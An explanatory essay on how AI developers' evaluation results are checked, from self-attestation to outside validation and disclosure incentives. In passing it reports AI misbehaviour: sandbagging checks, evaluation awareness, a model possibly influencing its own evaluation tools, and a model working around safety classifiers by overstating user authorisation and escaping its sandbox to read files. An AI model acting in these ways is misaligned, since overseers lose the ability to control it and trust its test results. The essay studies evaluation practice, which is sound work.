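# Self-attestation, peer review and independent validation of AI evaluation results

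## What an evaluation result claims and three ways to vouch for it

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish the findings. Some tests measure ordinary usefulness, such as writing software, while others measure abilities that could do harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a network. People outside the company rarely have the evidence behind the published figures, so they rely on someone to vouch for them. The developer can do that alone (self-attestation), qualified people from outside the team that ran the tests can examine the team's evidence and reasoning (peer review), or an outside party can run its own tests (independent validation).

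Most of the claims appear in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and sets out test results and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, meaning harm from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. A risk report contains an argument as well as a record. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose, given their capabilities and the company's measures against that risk. The second is 186 pages long and rates four kinds of threat, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the company's rules for these documents, some of which cover redaction and external review.

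### Five links in one sentence

Such documents often contain claims like this invented one: "The model scored 12% on a test of dangerous skill, so it is below our threshold." Suppose the test has 50 tasks, the model solved six, and the threshold is 20%. This claim depends on five things: which version of the model the developer tested, how it drew out the model's ability, how it scored the runs, which results it reported, and whether the conclusion follows. Any one of these can be flawed even if the other four are sound.

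The version matters because a developer rarely has just one. Training produces a series of snapshots, and the company may release the final one with more than one set of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A score of 12% with those safeguards on would be weak evidence about Mythos. A single result may also draw on several snapshots. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) that used 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of the final model and two partly trained snapshots. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,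 Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments, warns that even the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities depending on which provider serves it.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes further training. A low score can result from a weak model or poor elicitation. The number of tries alone can change the score. If a model has an independent 12% chance of solving each task on each try, its chance of solving a given task within ten tries is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. If it instead always solves the same 12% of tasks and never the others, its score after ten tries is still 12%. The average single-try score is 12% in both cases, so only the run-by-run record can distinguish them.

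A result also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model may use. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.8, replacing "a 1M token limit" in one passage with "an unlimited token budget". This small edit greatly changes how readers should interpret the result, because a score under a tight limit might rise with a larger budget. Tools can matter even more. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum critique of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, highlights a 427-fold speedup produced with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. But evaluators who tune their prompts on the same tasks they report will overstate the model's ability, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in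 elicitation.

Next, a person or an automated grader has to decide whether each run succeeded. The grader is often another language model working from a grading guide, so the network's guidance calls for checking such graders against human judgement on a sample. A model can gain marks without skill by finding a solution file left in the test environment. It can also lose marks through a formatting error or a subtle refusal that the grader marks as inability. On a test of dangerous skill, lost marks are the greater worry, and a few can change the result. If the grader wrongly failed five runs in the invented example, the true score is 11 out of 50, or 22%, which puts the model over the threshold. The forum critique also raises the possibility that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, on the model's own evaluation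 infrastructure, and acknowledged that such influence was possible in principle. The company found no evidence of dangerous goals, but the critique calls that reasoning circular.

Reporting can mislead even when every published number is right. If the developer had run the test under four settings and obtained 12%, 14%, 18% and 24%, the sentence about 12% would be true but would still give readers the wrong idea. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (a US nonprofit), warns that organisations with wide freedom to test their own systems may choose methods likely to give favourable outcomes, or understate unfavourable ones. Simple mistakes also happen. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected a score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. The difference was too small to matter, but an outsider without the underlying records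 would have had trouble spotting the error.

The inference marked by "so" is uncertain, partly because 50 tasks is a small sample. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 21% around six successes, which includes the threshold. More tasks would narrow the interval, but they would not establish that the test measures the skill the threshold concerns (construct validity) or that behaviour in the test carries over to real use. A model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) may act differently during it, and it can recognise the test without putting that into words.

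The conclusion may also rest on things other than the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Any error in the Fable 5 assessment would carry over to the assessment of Opus 5. The conclusion may also depend on an unstated assumption that safeguards work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous material. Even a careful rerun of a capability test would not have exposed that gap.

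### Who can check which link

Self-attestation is the developer's own statement that a result or safety claim is true, with no outside check. Its one advantage is that the company has access to the relevant material, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). The agency added that organisations may be "more forgiving" of themselves than outsiders would be.

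Peer review is the examination of a developer's evidence and reasoning by qualified people outside the team that produced them, usually without repeating the tests. In independent validation, an outside party either repeats the developer's test or runs its own. An evaluator can confirm a score by rerunning the same test, but needs a different one to find out whether the original was a good test. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists confirmation of claims, methodological independence and additional expertise among the uses of third-party assessment.

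With a cooperative developer and a competent checker, the three modes reach the five links roughly as follows.

| Link | Self-attestation | Peer review | Independent validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer knows the version; nobody else confirms it | Reviewers can find gaps in the record but cannot match the record to the model | Evaluators know what access they received; matching it to the released model takes further evidence |
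| Elicitation | The developer can try every method, including further training | Reviewers can judge whether the described effort was adequate | Evaluators can try other prompts, tools and budgets, as far as access and time allow |
| Scoring | The developer can inspect every run | Reviewers can examine the grading guide, and runs if they receive them | Evaluators can score their own runs, but need logs to rescore the developer's |
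| Results reported | Only the developer knows what it left out | Reviewers can ask for missing results but may not learn that they exist | Evaluators add results that the developer did not select, if they are free to publish |
| Conclusion | The developer judges its own argument | Reviewers can test the argument directly | New results can contradict the conclusion; they do not by themselves repair a bad inference |

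Independent validation gives less assurance than one might expect about which version of a model was tested. An evaluator who uses an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, tests whichever model the developer has connected to it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose statistical signatures that would let auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. They expect this confirmation, and the detection of cherry-picked results, only from the second of their four AI Assurance Levels upwards.

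Peer review is good at checking reasoning, which testing does poorly. A good reviewer can find flaws in the inference from the 12% figure to safety without running the model, but would probably approve a sound argument based on a false log.

### Words borrowed from product testing and accountancy

Other industries already have names for these arrangements. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), an international vocabulary standard, classifies checks by who does them. A check is first-party if the organisation doing it provides the thing being assessed or is itself being assessed. It is second-party if whoever does it has a user's interest in that thing, as a purchaser or a regulator acting for consumers does. It is third-party if whoever does it is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An audit by an outside consultant is still first-party if the provider controls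 the consultant and the consultant works on its behalf.

In the standard, attestation means issuing a statement that somebody has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. A first-party attestation is called a declaration, and a third-party attestation about a product or organisation is generally called a certification. A developer's statement about its 12% is therefore a declaration. Certification would strengthen it less than readers might expect if the specified requirement were still "our threshold", because the certifier would be confirming that the model met a limit the developer had chosen.

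Some of the standard's terms have different meanings in AI evaluation. The standard defines verification as confirming that something is true, including results already obtained, and validation as confirming that something is plausible for a specific intended use. Repeating a test to see whether the result is 12% again is therefore closer to ISO's verification, although people in AI often call it independent validation. "Peer assessment" in the standard means assessment by representatives of other bodies in an agreement group, which is a different activity from experts reading a risk report.

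AI researchers also use the party labels loosely. Bogen notes that many analysts reserve "second party" for a reviewer under contract to the organisation under review, whereas ISO/IEC warns against confusing its labels with the parties to a contract. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define third-party assessment as the work of people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include another department of the same company. Researchers also differ on "audit", which Kim and colleagues use for work that focuses on a system's outcomes, while Brundage and colleagues also include the organisation's practices and governance. A reader who sees "third-party audit" in a system card therefore still has to find out who controlled the work and what it covered.

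Accountants separately ask how much confidence a check justifies. The main source is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for checking information other than past financial statements. It centers on engagement risk, the risk that the checker expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information contains an error large enough to matter. Reasonable assurance requires the checker to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level, while limited assurance allows less work and a higher risk.

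Reasonable assurance leads to a positive conclusion and limited assurance to a negative one, in the terms used by ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from a British accountancy body. A positive conclusion on the invented example might read "the model's score is fairly stated", and a negative one "nothing came to our attention that suggests the score is materially wrong". The negative form is easy to over-read, because a checker who looked at very little could write it honestly. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* explains that limited assurance ranges from just above an inconsequential gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so the checker has to summarise the procedures performed. Evaluators of AI models face the same problem. In one sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, a three-week evaluation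 through an API found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion would seem much stronger if it didn't mention the three weeks and the API.

Reasonable assurance is not certainty either. IAASB gives several reasons, including selective testing and evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. The board also holds that criteria unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other. For AI, this means a threshold with no sensible connection to danger is still a bad one, however thoroughly an outsider confirms that the model falls below it.

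The same standard makes a distinction close to the one between peer review and independent validation. In an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks a measurement someone else has made, while in a direct engagement the practitioner measures the subject. The match is imperfect because accountants checking another party's figures may repeat some of that party's procedures, and peer reviewers of AI evaluations usually don't.

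### Four properties of a reviewer

ISO/IEC defines independence narrowly, as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. But calling a reviewer "independent" often also implies that they have access, expertise and authority. Access is what the reviewer can see and test. Expertise is the ability to make sense of it. Authority is the power to make something happen afterwards, such as a correction or a delayed release.

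Independence comes in degrees. Bogen considers whether the organisation controls which systems an inquiry covers, what questions reviewers may ask and whether findings become public. Bogen also considers whether the reviewer wants a lasting relationship with the organisation or others like it. The Center's scheme has three broad degrees of independence, with trade-offs between their strengths and weaknesses.

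| Independence | Typical arrangement | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | People with direct, privileged access assess the organisation or system | Thorough self-assessment and a written trail for later scrutiny | Leaders control resources, lines of inquiry and disclosure |
| Medium | A credible and reasonably disinterested party verifies the system or the organisation's practices | Some confidence that the organisation made reasonable efforts | A contract, or the hope of another, may soften findings |
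| High | An impartial party investigates without limits on scope or on how it describes findings | Discovery of neglected risks and outside pressure to deal with them | Often no inside access, and usually no chance to test before release |

Two audits of hiring software show how much arrangements in the middle row can vary. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, without stating how far it had influenced the findings. Academic researchers who audited another hiring company, pymetrics, made their contract, protocol and budget public. They received the money as a university research grant before delivering results, and pymetrics had no right to edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Both audits involved a formal relationship with the company, but outsiders could judge the independence of the pymetrics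 audit far better. Other scholars still criticised it for apparent conflicts of interest.

An employee on a testing team may have excellent access and expertise but depend on managers for permission to pursue a problem or share it. Research that Bogen cites found that companies often fail to act on negative results from internal evaluations. A journalist is free to publish anything but can often test only the public version of a system. Such testing can mislead, because a system may pass statistical tests for bias and still reach its answers through unacceptable stereotypes that don't show in its outputs.

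Outside experts invited in by a developer can have skill and some access but no power over the outcome. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, worked with leading developers on model evaluations and made clear that nobody should mistake this work for meaningful oversight. Bogen therefore discusses the work under low independence, even though METR is a separate organisation.

Authority can also exist without the ability to judge the evidence, as when a court or procurement agency has to rule on statistics it lacks the expertise to interpret. It can be partial, too. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in the company's governance structure, to request external review of its risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. These powers concern whether a review happens and who conducts it, and do not include stopping a release because of what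 the reviewers find. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over the fairness of its algorithms combined the properties more closely. The company had to engage an independent reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness, the agreement specified what information the reviewer would receive, and disputes could go to a court.

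## Self-attestation: how developers test and report on their own models

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and drew the conclusions. It describes one of these tests, on designing RNA sequences, in enough detail for a reader to follow it from the choice of task to the published conclusion.

### From a test run to a system card

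The test concerns Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which a model crosses if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can safely test that directly, so Anthropic chose a harmless task that needs one of the relevant skills. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed experiment. It has to predict the scores of further sequences, then design new ones that would score highly. The sequences are unpublished, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic considers the task necessary but insufficient evidence of an ability to design biological sequences. It set two marks for a notable result: a mean score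 above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and a mean score above the best of them.

To elicit Mythos 5.1's abilities, Anthropic gave it eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. In a second version of the test, Anthropic supplied eight graded reports from an older model's attempts and raised the limits to 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 did better on every metric, so the first version had not drawn out everything the model could do.

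Anthropic then sent the outputs to Dyno, which graded them by the rubric it uses for people. The prediction score is a Spearman correlation, which measures how well the model ranked the sequences. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation between the model's ranking and the true one. The design score is the true score of the best sequence the model proposed. Outside grading removes one opportunity for bias, although Anthropic still ran the model and controlled which outputs Dyno received.

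Small changes in scoring could change the conclusion when a result is near a threshold. For another test in the card, a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic updated the software between models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 under the new one, which reverses their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and they don't affect the conclusion here because both models scored far above the experts' average of 0.221 under either version.

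On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 passed the first mark for both prediction and design, and one of its runs beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic also reported two newer metrics that it had found better at separating recent models. A developer that changes metrics after seeing results could pick flattering ones, but Anthropic kept applying its marks to the original two metrics. Its charts omit any runs that scored below the median human. The caption discloses this, but a reader who skips it may assume the plotted points show all eight runs.

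Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches top performers on this task but still falls short of the CB-2 threshold, mainly because people who worked with the model on weapons scenarios found weaknesses. For example, it rarely had original ideas, and it reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. But the testers generally used an earlier snapshot with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in that version. If so, the evidence that kept the model below the threshold came from a version that looked weaker than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence.

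Anthropic also relied on judgement to interpret a test of whether the model could run covert influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (too easy to show differences between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Both objections may be right, but an outsider would want to know whether Anthropic would have raised them if the model had scored below the range.

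Colleagues may review such conclusions before publication. Anthropic gave its internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it had removed from the public version of its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier Anthropic report on misalignment risk, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), names its two internal reviewers, and the company published their review alongside one by METR. METR received a draft of an internal review when it examined part of the February 2026 risk report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Internal reviewers can catch mistakes, but they work for the company whose claims they are checking.

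Sign-off is the least visible step. Anthropic writes that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, and it uses "we" when stating its own determinations. The contents list of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card has no entry for who approved the conclusions or the release. The company vouches for the document, but a reader cannot tell which person would have to explain an error.

Anthropic sometimes corrects a system card after publishing it. Two days after publishing the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it fixed figures labelled with the wrong model and corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". Anthropic also removes some text from the public versions of its risk reports. It says this text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit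 to justify it. In the February 2026 risk report, it redacted one entire appendix, including the title.

### What only the developer can do

Much of the evidence in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card would have been unavailable to an outsider. Anthropic tested several snapshots during training, reviewed training data, examined the model's internal workings and monitored how its own staff used the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside evaluator with a few weeks of API access would probably never see behaviour that rare, and would have no view of the company's internal use.

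A developer can also work faster, because it doesn't have to negotiate access or wait for a finished model. If a snapshot behaves badly, the people who trained it can look for the cause in the training environment and then test the next snapshot.

Some tests are also too dangerous to share freely. Anthropic's weapons tests used a version of the model that mostly doesn't refuse, on scenarios that a malicious reader would find useful. This is a reason to limit who takes part, but outsiders can still be included. Anthropic's panels included external specialists in biological and chemical defence. An outside testing partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic reported the incident and rated it low severity.

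A developer can also disclose failures that nobody else knows about. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and revealed an internal model that it does not plan to release. The same report disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biology filters, which lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). These disclosures did not help Anthropic's image, but thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the company had revealed much that "it did not have to disclose" and took the report as moderately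 good news. That judgement assumed that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of it, which readers of a self-attested report cannot check.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. It argues that internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a test that depends on secret techniques or on infrastructure that a company can't safely share. It also concedes that developers may lack the data or expertise to test highly specialised or classified subjects.

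The Forum's members would benefit from keeping most testing in-house, so the Forum is not neutral on the question. The argument about knowledge is still sound, and the monitoring of Mythos 5.1 supports it. That argument justifies keeping internal testing, but not accepting the results without an outside check.

### How much a reader can check

In June 2026 a research coalition measured how much documentation accompanies published evaluation results. To decide what a good report should contain, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice for *Evaluation Cards*, then interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about the design. Their software collects results from a community repository and public leaderboards, matches the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing information. The collection held about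 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

The most basic check is whether an outsider would have the settings needed to rerun a test. For an ordinary benchmark, it requires two settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the maximum number of tokens. For a model working as an agent, it also requires the testing software and the evaluation's plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* reports that about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation. Even that documentation may omit the hardware and the random seed, a number that lets someone repeat a randomised process, because the check doesn't cover them.

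The 3% covers results from developers and outsiders together. Reuel and colleagues compared the two groups on 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported scores. Developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average, so even outsiders left out most of what a reader would need. The sample is small, and some settings may be missing because of how the database collects results. It could easily miss a setting that a developer mentions only deep in a long PDF.

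Anthropic's RNA test is better documented than most, but its description would still fail this check because it includes a token allowance but no temperature. Even with the temperature, an outsider could not rerun the test, because the sequences are secret.

Readers can seldom compare a score with a second result, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and the parties may have used different settings, which is one possible reason why OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI published different scores for the model o3 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A disagreement therefore isn't proof that anyone misreported, but it does show that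 a single published score can be a poor guide to what another tester would find.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, looked at what developers leave out altogether. It examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each source from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

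Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside work by subject, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it measured bias. They included developers' release reports whatever the reports covered, and gave them a zero on every subject they left out. Readers will find more detail in a dedicated outside study than in a system card, but this doesn't show that outsiders are more than three times as thorough. The figures also measure how much a source reports, not how good its methods were.

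The trend in developers' own reports avoids this problem because it compares these reports only with each other. Detail about environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that companies could provide it. Reporting on bias also declined, but unevenly. Its average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the last in the study, while the average for environmental costs fell from 0.27 to 0.18.

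Only developers can report with authority on their data sources, costs, infrastructure and use of moderators' labour, but readers can't use that knowledge unless developers publish it. In the study, only about 8% of developers' release reports contained anything on the labour of data workers and moderators.

### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Readers can see when a report omits a test setting, but they may have no way to tell that it omits a result. This can happen with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that developers like to quote. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with score A beats a model with score B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64%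 of the time, and one with an 11-point lead wins just under 52%.

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement, quoted in *llama 4* by the programmer and blogger Willison, said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on a leaderboard based on human votes. That placed it just below Google's best model. Testers then noticed that Meta had released a different version, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. They added the public version to the leaderboard, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, although the gaps between models were often marginal, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*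 (2025).

Meta's sentence was literally true, since it mentioned an experimental version, but it misled readers who assumed they could download a model with that score. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

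Weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies were testing many private variants on Arena and publishing a score only for the one they chose to release. The researchers collected about 5,800 Arena contests between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in them to their makers. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate image leaderboard, and Google had ten. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that interest.

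This practice tends to inflate the published score, because the highest of several noisy measurements is likely to be too high, but the size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Those figures can't both describe the same set-up. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the scores vary. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

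In a real experiment, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, and the ranges for the two variants also overlap slightly. But with noise on this scale, a company might gain several places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score.

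LMArena's reply is persuasive about lucky scores, because fresh votes after release will correct them. But those votes will not remove the advantage of a company that tries 27 variants and releases the one voters actually prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, since it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. However, the published score then comes from a model selected for its appeal to Arena's voters, and may be a poor measure of how the model does elsewhere. Willison was disappointed that LMArena had skipped over the unpublished scores, which would have helped outsiders judge how well each company was building useful models.

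The rules later changed, but only in part. In a policy dated 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) explicitly allowed companies to test several variants before release. The organisation was later renamed Arena. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, a score from before a model's release stays "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

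Their first two recommendations were to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company may test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither. Under it, Arena still lets a company test multiple variants and sends the results to the company privately.

### What makes a self-reported result informative

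The written confirmation that Arena requires is also a self-attestation. It is worth more than a general assurance of honesty because it makes one specific claim that someone could later disprove. Developers could make the rest of an evaluation result easier to check by making similarly specific claims about it.

Developers could start by naming the test, model version, settings, metric and threshold before the first run. Researchers in other fields call this preregistration, and it makes later changes of plan visible. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field was empty for every benchmark in the collection. Fixed plans can become outdated in a field that moves this quickly. Recent models have exceeded the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill, and the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. A plan from a year earlier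 would have required it to run them even though the results would no longer be very informative. Developers could solve most of this problem by keeping a dated record of each change and reporting the old and new metrics side by side for a while. Anthropic came close to doing this on the RNA task.

If developers released their test code and run transcripts, outsiders could look for grading mistakes, leaked answers and refusals counted as inability. After the Llama 4 dispute, Arena's operators released more than 2,000 contests for public review. A developer can't do the same with transcripts about weapons, and published test questions may end up in the next model's training data. But secrecy sometimes goes further. Anthropic relied heavily on its staff's experience with Mythos 5.1 to conclude that the model is not close to replacing the company's researchers, and it quotes no specific examples.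 It relied partly on internal measures to conclude that AI has not doubled the pace of its research, and it redacted many of those measures from the public risk report. In both cases, readers can follow the reasoning but can check very little of the evidence.

Reporting all runs means including discarded variants, failed attempts and settings that gave worse scores, with a reason for each exclusion. Readers also need to know what the total covers. In August 2026, Anthropic faced questions from Congress about security incidents involving its models. The company had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the 141,006 runs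 were nearly all of the company's evaluations or a small part of them.

Finally, a named person should sign for the result, stating what they checked and facing consequences if the statement proves false. Bowman and colleagues put their names to Anthropic's 2025 report on misalignment risk, so readers know who did the reasoning. A signatory would also need the authority to obtain the underlying records and a duty to answer questions about them. According to the congressional letter, Anthropic had failed to answer several earlier questions fully. If an executive had signed for the review of the 141,006 runs, Congress would at least have known whom to ask.

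## Why developers have reason to report favourable results

AI evaluations mostly don't meet the conditions that would lead developers to disclose their test results in full voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the economic argument for voluntary disclosure in 1981. They reasoned, soundly under those conditions, that sellers will reveal what they know about their products because buyers treat silence as bad news.

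### When silence is bad news

Suppose five developers each have one model, and the models' safety grades are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know these grades but not which model has which, and they pay in proportion to the grade they expect. If nobody discloses, customers expect 60 from everyone, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by proving their grades. Customers then expect 40 from the three that stay silent, which gives the developer with 60 a reason to disclose. Customers then expect 30 from the remaining two, so the developer with 40 discloses as well, and customers can work out that the last model has a grade of 20.

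Economists call this process unravelling. If it always worked, laws requiring disclosure would waste money. But in their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) count eight assumptions that unravelling depends on, many of them strong, and note that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets.

One assumption is that buyers can verify what sellers tell them. In the version in *Module 13*, the economist Georgiadis's lecture notes, a seller may stay silent or make a vague true statement about its grade, such as "at least 60", but not a plainly false one. Sceptical buyers who hear "at least 60" assume the grade is exactly 60. Similarly, someone who reads that a model scored "below our threshold", with no number, should assume that it scored just below. Readers of a system card can rarely check the number itself, because nearly all published results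 omit some of the settings needed to rerun the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. If a developer with a grade of 20 can claim 80 without anyone noticing, buyers have little reason to believe a true claim of 80, and the process never starts.

Disclosure also has to be cheap. Suppose proving a grade costs as much as 25 grade points are worth. The developers with grades of 80 and 100 still disclose, but the one with 60 would gain only 20 points over the average of 40 among those that stay silent. It therefore stays silent too, as do the two below it, and customers can no longer tell a middling model from the worst one.

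For an AI developer, the biggest drawback of disclosure may be what rivals learn. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a mathematical model in which a laboratory can publish a verified warning about a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, and the competitor may invest sooner as a result. Advanced laboratories lose more from this pursuit, so they withhold warnings more often, even though their warnings are probably the ones that outsiders most need. Ding also finds that adding a narrower, confidential channel can sharply reduce the pursuit that each warning triggers. The work is theoretical. It shows that the incentive could exist, but doesn't measure how often it changes what real companies publish.

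Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Duke University's teaching slides on the subject (2025) include the condition that the manager always has the information and the market knows it. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers have no information, those with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. If a system card gives no result for a particular biology test, the model may have done alarmingly well, or nobody may have run the test. Outsiders can seldom tell which, just as visitors to Chatbot Arena could not know that Meta had 27 private variants there. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) brings several of these obstacles into one framework by treating each as a cost of disclosure that varies and that only the seller can see. Readers then can't infer much from silence, because they don't know how high that cost was.

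Requiring developers to publish everything would not fully solve this. Dranove and Jin describe research in which mandatory disclosure leads sellers to collect less information. A drug company that must publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies of them. An AI developer under a similar rule could avoid unfavourable results by skipping a test, unless the rule also specified which tests it had to run.

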